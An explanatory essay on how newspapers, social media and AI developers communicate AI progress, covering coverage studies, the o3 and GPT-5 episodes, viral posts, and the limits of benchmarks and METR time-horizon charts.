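The reporter also has to choose what to compare the model with. The same model can be slightly better than the previous record-holder, much better than the best model of a year earlier, and worse than the company's chief executive promised. The third comparison makes the best headline because it involves conflict and a powerful person who may have been wrong.

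If the launch does become a story, follow-ups are easier to justify. Galtung and Ruge predicted that a subject stays in the news for a while after it first makes headlines, even when later developments are much smaller. A newspaper that has just declared a slowdown can therefore cover the next disappointing model as part of the same story.

### What researchers have counted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known early study, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets and found that coverage followed the industry's lead. Industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention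 to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets paid more attention to ethics and discrimination.

That was four years before ChatGPT, and coverage has since grown greatly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, an average of about 6,800 a month.

Recent studies differ on the tone of the coverage, largely because they examined different material. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) sorted 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by hand and found 47% positive and 32% neutral. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. It called this "an optimistic bias", but the coverage is biased only if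 events were less good than the headlines suggested, and counting headlines can't establish that.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies were mostly cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Relying on a company's word may make reporters kinder, but articles with no other sources are probably also more often simple product announcements.

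#### Is the American press hard on AI?

A newspaper's low opinion of AI can reflect how it covers everything. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested this with 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They downloaded 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from January 2022 to September 2024, and kept the 8,924 that were about AI. For comparison, they drew 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region.

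The researchers then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate each article as positive, neutral or negative and to give the lesson of the story in a sentence and a few keywords. They wrote eight versions of the instructions and picked one at random for each article so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. In a sample of 100 articles, human readers found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings agreed only weakly to moderately.

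North American stories about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about their other subjects, as their comparison articles had a 40.8% chance of being negative.

North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary moral about AI, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's sentiment. They used the same language models to classify both sentiment and moral, so part of that reduction may come from how the models classify text. The result is still evidence against the idea that American journalists have singled AI out for gloomy coverage.

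Tone is also a poor guide to what readers learn about capability. A frightening article about AI that hacks banks makes AI seem very capable, and might leave readers more concerned and expecting faster progress. A cheerful article about a chatbot that writes birthday poems doesn't make AI seem very capable, and might have neither effect.

#### How much attention goes to capability

Newspapers mostly write about how AI affects people. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed AI's effects on society and the economy more often than its effects on culture or politics. These priorities are sensible for a general newspaper, but they mean that readers hear more about adoption and effects than about how the newest systems perform in tests.

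The clearest evidence that coverage favours single events comes from health. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases and social media posts. Most of the material was "episodic", meaning it dealt with an isolated case and left out the wider consequences for society. News articles and press releases were more likely than TikTok or Reddit posts to include those consequences, but an article could do so without mentioning how quickly the models were improving.

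None of these findings shows how often news stories compare a model with one from a year earlier, or whether their claims about capability matched the test results available at the time. A researcher could code a sample of stories for both. Without those figures, the case that the press misses AI progress depends heavily on a few well-known episodes.

### December 2024: o3 and the slowdown headlines

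OpenAI announced o3 on Friday 20 December 2024, with record scores on several of the hardest benchmarks. François Chollet, who co-created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark and has a reputation as a sceptic about scaling, called it a "genuine breakthrough". Lovely complained that many mainstream news sites didn't mention o3 in the following weeks, while headlines in The Wall Street Journal, WIRED and The New York Times around that time suggested AI was slowing down.

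He gave no count of articles and didn't name the sites that had ignored o3. The New York Times and WIRED, two of the three publications he criticised for their headlines, each ran a story on o3 the day it was announced. Other sites may well have missed it, and readers could easily have overlooked a single story.

The announcement was also poorly suited to becoming big news. It came just before Christmas, the public couldn't use the model until April 2025, and the achievement was a set of scores on tests few readers had heard of. The slowdown, though, was already a story. The Information and Bloomberg had reported that Google and Anthropic were struggling to get the gains they expected, and Ilya Sutskever's remarks had attached a famous name to the idea.

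Both stories could be true. Sutskever was talking about the gains from making models bigger, while o3 improved largely through more training in reasoning and more computation spent on each answer. A reporter could accurately have written that one method was running into trouble while another took over. A headline that presented the first method's trouble as a slowdown in AI as a whole was wrong, even if the article beneath it was careful.

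Editors also had a legitimate reason for restraint, because most of the scores came from OpenAI. When Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. This gap shows why an editor might want to wait for an independent result before reporting a breakthrough. It doesn't prove OpenAI's score false, because the two tests used different problems and probably allowed the model different amounts of computation.

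The volume of coverage is little help in judging who was right. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports increases in AI headlines in October 2024 and January 2025, but not in December, when o3 was announced. This is consistent with Lovely's complaint, but the Christmas holidays could also explain it. The paper's collection of headlines covers the relevant weeks, so searching it for "o3" and "slowdown" would be an easy way to start checking his claim.

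### August 2025: GPT-5 as a disappointment

GPT-5 got plenty of attention, but many people judged it a disappointment, and some took it as proof that AI had stalled. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) said he thought a story was circulating, particularly among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was "a massive failure", progress had more or less stopped, and AI was basically useless anyway. This is one podcaster's impression of the coverage. His employer, 80,000 Hours, encourages people to work on risks from AI, which gives it reasons to stress rapid progress.

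There was a much better argument that AI progress was slowing, and the computer scientist Cal Newport made one version of it in The New Yorker that August, in an essay about what would follow if AI didn't get much better than it already was. He argued that bigger models had stopped delivering the expected leaps, and that companies had turned to refining the models they already had. In his view, those refinements helped with particular tasks but didn't improve models across the board, as scaling once had.

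Wiblin explains the technical reasons many people in the industry also expected slower progress. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't, and a model that had become far better at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight.

More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Increasing thinking time from zero to one minute was feasible, but increasing it from one minute to ten or a hundred for every question users ask would take more chips than existed.

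Training models to reason also appeared to use computation inefficiently. A model might write hundreds of pages on a problem and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, per unit of computation, a model might learn as little as a millionth as much from this kind of training as from the older method of predicting the next word. Over 2025, the forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Journalists who reported a change of mood therefore had grounds for doing so.

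Wiblin wasn't fully convinced by this reasoning, even though it explained the change of mood. He pointed out that AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they had found something else to scale up. He also noted that GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend that Epoch AI had measured since April 2024.

This is partly why GPT-5 made an awkward story. A model that lands on the trend line has little news value because it surprises nobody who follows the trend, but it is still a surprise if it falls short of two years of anticipation. The name raised expectations further, because it led people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, so GPT-5 could be far ahead of GPT-4 and only slightly ahead of the best model people already had.

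Later results went against the claim that progress had stopped. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 174 in November 2026. It rose 24 points in 15 months, about as much as it had in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Costs fell too. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 per question. This matters a lot to anyone who might use the model, but reporters can easily leave it out of a story about whether the new flagship is smarter than the old one.

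Newport's argument about breadth has held up better than the prediction people drew from it. Models did become much better at working on their own, but Wiblin had expected any such gain to come from training specifically on those tasks, which is roughly the kind of improvement Newport described. METR's finding in November 2026 that models still couldn't design a useful new evaluation also suggests that progress remains uneven. People who argued for a slowdown underestimated how far a long series of specific improvements could go, but an index built from benchmarks may overstate that kind of progress.

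The New Yorker essay also complicates Galtung and Ruge's hope that slower publications would correct the daily papers. A magazine writer has room to examine a trend over several years but can still misjudge where it is going.

### DeepSeek and Mythos

Some AI news does reach almost everyone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company.

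DeepSeek's R1 was a smaller advance in AI capability than o3, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier with much higher scores. But R1 gave journalists a rivalry between the US and China, an unknown company that had embarrassed famous ones, and a share price that fell on a particular day. It also appeared to have cost under $6 million to train, which was surprisingly little. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, and left out the research and failed experiments behind it, but these limits were reported less widely than the figure itself.

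People could also try R1 themselves, and for many users of free chatbots it would have been their first reasoning model. The public learned about reasoning models partly because a competitor gave one away several months after the capability first appeared.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A company saying its own product is too dangerous to sell is easier to report than a gradual improvement in cybersecurity skills, because it happens on a particular day and the possible consequences are easy to picture. Bank customers, for example, can see why it might concern them without understanding a benchmark.

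Explanations like these are easy to produce after the event. Harcup and O'Neill's final list has 15 news values, and almost any AI launch would satisfy at least one of them. If o3 had dominated the news, someone could have explained that just as neatly by pointing to surprise, a powerful company and a possible breakthrough. A fair test would score every major launch over a year or two on the news values, without looking at the coverage, and then check whether the scores predicted the number of stories.

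Still, coverage of DeepSeek and Mythos, unlike coverage of o3, was about something people or institutions had done, such as selling shares or withholding a product. Journalists brought in the capability to explain those actions. If that is typical, readers hear about a capability when somebody important reacts to it, which could be months after it appears, or never.

### Too much hype or too little coverage?

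Many critics of AI journalism make the opposite complaint to Lovely's, that reporters repeat whatever AI companies tell them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* makes this case, citing a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. It quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who complained that news organisations hype AI in every boom without checking what they wrote in the last one.

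The evidence for this is strongest in older coverage and business news. Brennen and colleagues found that UK outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims in 2018, and the Danish results suggest that articles about companies' use of AI still lean positive. In leading newspapers, by contrast, Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found fascination with systems like ChatGPT alongside a good deal of tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading.

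The press can hype AI and under-report its progress at the same time. Suppose a newspaper prints an executive's promise that AI will cure most diseases within a decade, but leaves out how much better models have become at fixing real software over the past year. It has printed a prediction that nobody can check yet and omitted a result that anyone with the software can test. Its readers may decide that the whole subject is sales talk.

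The two complaints do conflict when the only evidence is a company's own test score, as it mostly was with o3. An editor who runs the story on the front page risks spreading an exaggeration, but waiting for independent results could delay the news by months. She could report the score immediately, say who measured it, give the figure for a year earlier, and return to the story when independent results come in. News values discourage that last step, because a confirmation is neither new nor surprising.

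AI developers make accurate reporting harder by announcing models that outsiders can't yet use. They also benefit, up to a point, when the public overestimates or underestimates AI. Hype attracts customers and investors, and a public that considers AI a fad is unlikely to demand much regulation.

### Whether the coverage changes minds

None of the content analyses shows what readers came to believe. A newspaper can print many stories about a slowdown without persuading its readers, especially if they skip the technology pages or already have firm opinions.

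Research on attitudes to AI rarely connects news coverage with what people believe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, which measure beliefs but usually not their origins. Only 3.2%, or about eight publications, analysed news. Another 12.4% used survey experiments, which can in principle test whether reading a particular story changes people's answers.

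Zhou and colleagues cite a long-standing idea in media research that the press influences which subjects people think about much more than what they think of them. If that holds for AI, the choice of stories should mostly affect which developments people have heard of. People would know about DeepSeek but not o3, for example, while their expectations about the pace of progress would come mostly from other sources, such as their own experience or their general outlook on technology.

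Surveys in the months after GPT-5's release give this view slight support, since they show no sign that its reception caused a large and lasting shift towards the belief that AI had stalled. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, slightly more than half of Americans were surprised by how fast AI was developing, and LEAP's public respondents rated AI's future importance no lower in spring 2026 than in summer 2025. However, neither survey asked what people had read, and other events in those months could have cancelled out an effect of the GPT-5 coverage.

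Exponential-growth bias could also produce the public's low forecasts, so slowdown headlines aren't needed to explain them. The coverage could matter more for people who follow AI closely for their work and make decisions based on what they read. An investor or a minister's adviser who read in August 2025 that progress had stopped might have acted on it within weeks, and a national poll would not have detected that.

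## How social media spreads claims about AI progress

Other users and ranking software choose much of what people see on social media, as editors do at a newspaper. People outside the field can read AI researchers directly, but a screenshot or a frightening sentence can also reach far more people than the test or argument behind it. Some individual posts about AI drew tens of millions of views in 2026, but there is very little evidence about how they affected people's beliefs.

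### From a specialist's post to a headline

Suppose a researcher posts on X that a new model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours. The post first reaches mostly her followers, many of whom know that the figure refers to a 50% success rate on self-contained software tasks. Some of them like, repost or reply to it, and X uses those reactions to choose who sees it next.

X, then still Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The software estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in each of several ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. For three familiar reactions, the sum was:

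score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply)

For example, a careful post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply would score about 0.10. A provocative post with a 3% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.43, about four times as much, although readers are less likely to like it.

X has changed its system since then, so these weights illustrate the principle but don't describe today's feed. Amnesty International (2025) examined the platform's public code after the 2024 riots in Britain and concluded that its design made heated exchanges more likely. The riots involved false rumours about an attack in Southport, but replies could also give an angry argument about AI more reach.

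People shorten the researcher's result as they share it. A follower might post that AI can now do a full day's work. If someone else shares a screenshot of that post, readers lose the link to the test, where they could have learned that the result was for a 50% success rate on software tasks. A reporter might then write about the reaction, and anyone checking the original claim has to trace it back through several people's posts.

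A busy discussion may also include fewer people than it seems to. X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to post automatic replies, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, said most of them were spamming "thought leadership" about AI to attract paid promotion deals from AI companies, according to the marketing blog Relevant Audience. Some bot campaigns seem to go unnoticed. X claimed that 200 accounts from a Chinese bot farm had posted attacks on American data centres, but a Clemson University researcher found 59 accounts, whose 90 posts had no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

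### Negative words and short attention

The best evidence that people prefer bad news comes from headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

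This effect is small. The headlines drew about 5.7 million clicks from 370 million showings, or 154 clicks per 10,000, and an extra negative word would add between three and four. Sad words increased clicks while fearful ones slightly reduced them, so the study doesn't support the common claim that fear sells, at least for Upworthy's readers. It also measured clicks on headlines rather than shares of posts.

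Popular topics also fade quickly. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. The paper found similar acceleration elsewhere, including in cinema ticket sales and Reddit comments. The Twitter data are a decade old, and they measure how long a topic stays popular, not how long people remember it. Still, a medium where most popular topics stay popular for less than a day is badly suited to conveying a trend that takes a year to become clear.

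Zhou and colleagues also found that social media discussion of language models in health was generally positive and became more so over the two years they studied. TikTok and Reddit posts varied more in tone than professional coverage did, but contained little discussion of risks.

### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. The mistake was real and easy to reproduce. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so a model's input doesn't list the letters of a word one by one. Counting letters is therefore an unusually poor guide to what else a model can do. The joke spread through many posts, so nobody can reliably estimate its reach.

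A screenshot of this kind usually doesn't show how often the model gets the question right. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time and a million people ask, 50,000 get a wrong answer they can post, and the other 950,000 have little reason to share theirs. A cropped image may also hide the model's name, the date and whether the user had switched on reasoning.

In September 2024, OpenAI demonstrated that its new o1 model could count the r's in "strawberry," but the joke continued to spread. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people shared its answer that "blueberry" has three b's. This was a new mistake, so it was fair to point out, but the model generally got such questions right in its slower reasoning mode. Viral failures are hard to correct because they really happened. A critic can only reply that the example is unrepresentative or out of date, which is less fun to repeat than the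 joke. Anyone who has caught a chatbot in a silly mistake also has a reason to believe the joke.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published a 5,000-word essay on X in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet grasped how COVID would change their lives, and argued that AI was about to cause comparable upheaval. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he wrote it for his parents because he couldn't find anything both technically accurate and accessible to them.

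*Something Big Is Happening* had more than 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Fortune republished it, and its Wikipedia article cites a later figure of more than 80 million views.

X can count several views from the same person, so a post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* nevertheless described the essay's 72 million views as "more than a third of the platform's users". If the average viewer came across the essay four times, 72 million views would mean 18 million people. Many of them will have scrolled past without reading it, since 5,000 words take about 20 minutes to read.

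Shumer's essay itself left out some context. Shumer cited METR's time horizons as evidence of rapid progress, but the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that he hadn't mentioned the 50% success rate or the focus on software. The blogger Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and concluded that "almost nothing in the post is a lie", but that it presented real data without the caveats. Readers who saw only the preview in their feed missed more. Shumer told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, but the essay opens with the pandemic, so the preview showed the alarming opening and not this advice.

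Two other critics, Chilson and Frazier (2026), agreed in *Something big is happening in AI* that AI could complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Later evidence fits their mixed assessment fairly well. Measured time horizons kept growing quickly after February, while Todd found no large effect on employment by October.

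The essay's popularity itself became an argument for taking AI seriously. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes the editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post replied that if such a text could convince people, they should take AI's disruptive potential more seriously. This assumes that the essay did convince people, which its view count can't establish. Even if it did, that would show only that AI can help write persuasive prose, not that office workers are about to lose their jobs.

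Fortune ran Chilson and Frazier's criticism on 20 February, more than a week after the essay appeared. Nobody has published figures on how many of the essay's readers also saw a rebuttal. On X, the usual correction is a Community Note, which users write and which appears only if enough people who normally disagree rate it helpful. An essay that makes true statements but omits caveats is harder to correct this way than a false claim, and even obviously false claims can go uncorrected. DiResta, who studies online rumours, describes one about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election that attracted 50 proposed notes, none of which appeared.

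### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after about three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, four of those months at Anthropic. In a seven-post thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

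The thread gathered about 123 million views, roughly 70% of its total, in its first 24 hours. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by 13 September. Few more views followed, and on 25 September RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) still gave the total as just over 170 million.

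#### Why it spread

Earlier warnings had drawn far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI at 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 at about 1 million. Sharma's post drew about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's drew about one for every 1,000. Coxon's viewers were less likely to share his post, perhaps because it reached so many people who didn't care about AI. Its reach therefore doesn't show that his wording was unusually persuasive.

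Coxon's posts also didn't follow the usual path from specialist to newspaper, because the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about his resignation 18 minutes before the thread appeared. *Follow the Power*, a partisan account by Amuse on X that favours the White House adviser David Sacks, reports that three people from AI policy and forecasting groups quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the thread's warning 83 minutes after it went up and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

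Paddo attributes the thread's reach to the replies from Hubinger and other insiders. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that frightening claims attract attention and that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg". Lichtenberg points to the public's growing hostility to data centres and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the thread's view count doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

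These explanations are compatible, and one case isn't enough to rank them by importance. Existing advocacy networks probably helped at the start, but they had just as much reason to promote Leike, so they don't easily explain why Coxon drew 28 times as many views. If X published minute-by-minute view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply, researchers could test how much the reply mattered.

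#### What got lost

Much of the detail disappeared as the story spread. According to the translation in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, Coxon also wrote in the thread that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, which fits poorly with the more quotable line about what AI's builders believe. He added that he was optimistic about coordination between companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety. According to Zeteo, he said on CNN that AI's ability to improve itself scared him, not what models could already do.

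Some retellings changed the meaning or got details wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned Hubinger's estimate of a risk into a threat. Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", though X had counted views, not people. The software company MindStudio misnamed the man who quit Anthropic as "Jacob Kaczynski". Both supporters and critics called him a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

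The main follow-up was about how the post was publicised. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety was trying to book interviews for Coxon on 9 September, the day he told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires' questions. He told The Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but had not worked with any organisation to promote it beforehand. As Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted, the Pirate Wires report didn't challenge what he had said about AI. If the report is accurate, the post's spread was less spontaneous than it looked, but that doesn't show that his warning was wrong.

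### Do feeds bring people closer to the specialists?

Coxon's thread is the best example of social media giving outsiders access to insiders' views. An almost unused account reached an enormous audience, and anyone could read what a senior Anthropic researcher thought of the thread. Readers could learn from it that some insiders were afraid, but little about what AI could do or how fast it was improving. Coxon wrote that AI had progressed in hacking, research and acquiring resources, and that progress wasn't slowing, but gave no measurements.

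On ordinary days, feeds may do more to show people different posts. Bier has said that quoting a post can bring similar material into a user's feed for three to six months, according to BeInCrypto. If that is right, someone who quotes a joke about a chatbot's spelling in March could still be seeing such jokes in August, while a programmer who quotes benchmark results would see more benchmark results. Both would see posts about AI every day but could form opposite ideas of AI progress.

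It is plausible that personalized feeds show users different AI news, but this is poorly tested. Bier was describing X's system in an argument with cryptocurrency users, and Zhou and colleagues compared whole platforms, not the feeds of individual users. To find out how far users' AI news differs, researchers would need to record what the same people see over several months. Very large stories probably reach most users for a day or two, whatever their feeds usually show, but small steps in capability rarely become large stories.

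### Whether posts change beliefs

View counts don't show whether people read a post, believed it or remembered it a week later. Polls taken after a viral post don't settle this either. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) claims that belief in the danger of extinction "rose on cue" after Coxon's resignation. It cites a 2025 poll in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and a mid-September 2026 poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk. "Somewhat likely" and "moderate risk" mean different things, so the gap could exist even if nobody had changed their mind.

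Researchers have run better tests on political posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Changing how much hostile political content people saw shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Feeds can therefore affect attitudes, at least slightly and briefly.

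A similar experiment could show some people more viral AI failures, others more test results and others more warnings, and then ask everyone what AI can do now, how fast it is improving and how worried they are. The groups might well answer differently, since a spelling joke seems most likely to lower people's estimates of what AI can do, while a resignation seems most likely to raise their concern. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of a story as big as Coxon's, though, because people whose feeds left it out would still hear about it from the news or their friends.

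## How experts and companies communicate AI progress

Many claims about AI in newspapers and on social media come from material that researchers or AI companies published, such as a table of scores, a chart or a safety report. This material usually contains more caveats than the claims that spread from it. But even a careful reader can't learn everything she needs from the original material, partly because the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

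### Benchmark scores

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam under Anthropic's own test conditions, but readers can't tell from this score whether the model would make a good colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, fell short of the standard it expects of its employees. The tasks came from a single research organisation, but they are closer to most office work than exam questions are.

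A score is a poor guide to how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claiming AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. A long run of record scores is still good evidence that models are improving, but it doesn't show whether the latest gain was bigger than the one before.

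### METR's chart

METR's time-horizon chart uses hours of human work instead of percentages, which makes it much easier to understand but also easier to misread. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up, and AI companies competing for the highest point on it.

Each point represents one model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate, on the vertical axis. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

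#### What 16 hours means

A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for that long.

A 16-hour METR task also differs from two days of an employee's work. METR gives the model complete instructions, so the model doesn't have to work out what a customer wants or persuade a colleague to help. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

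The horizon can be far shorter outside software. In a January 2026 note on the chart's limitations, one of its creators at METR (2026) wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held for Mythos, a 16-hour software horizon would mean a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks. He estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

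OpenAI's data on its own research offer another way to compare the chart with ordinary work. By autumn 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's new tasks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. However, he derived the METR-style estimates from Epoch AI's index, so they aren't METR measurements.

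OpenAI's figures may understate progress if its researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve. A single time horizon also can't convey how much success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them for users.

#### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Mythos had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Models succeed more often on shorter tasks, so anyone who wants a more reliable result has to give them less to do. METR's curve has this form:

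chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If Mythos's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its 80% horizon implies that b is about 0.84. The curve would then give a 98% success rate on tasks of about ten minutes. Some work is worth handing over only at that level of reliability, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

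The ten-minute figure illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks, but it isn't a measurement. METR estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% and 80% figures also aren't independent, because METR derives both from a single curve that it fits to all the results with only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

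#### How precise the points are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The January note says its author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

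The time horizons of the best models are hard to estimate because METR had too few tasks that those models fail. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the data behind the 2025 results, when the leading models' horizons were in that range. Success or failure on a single task therefore changes the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The way METR analyses the results also affects the estimates more when hard tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that March, the horizons of recent AI models fell more than those of older ones, so progress looked slightly slower.

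The long-term trend is much more reliable than any single point. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, and if it were 24 hours, 4.1 months. A twofold error in the latest point therefore changes the trend only slightly, though it matters a lot to someone deciding what to delegate.

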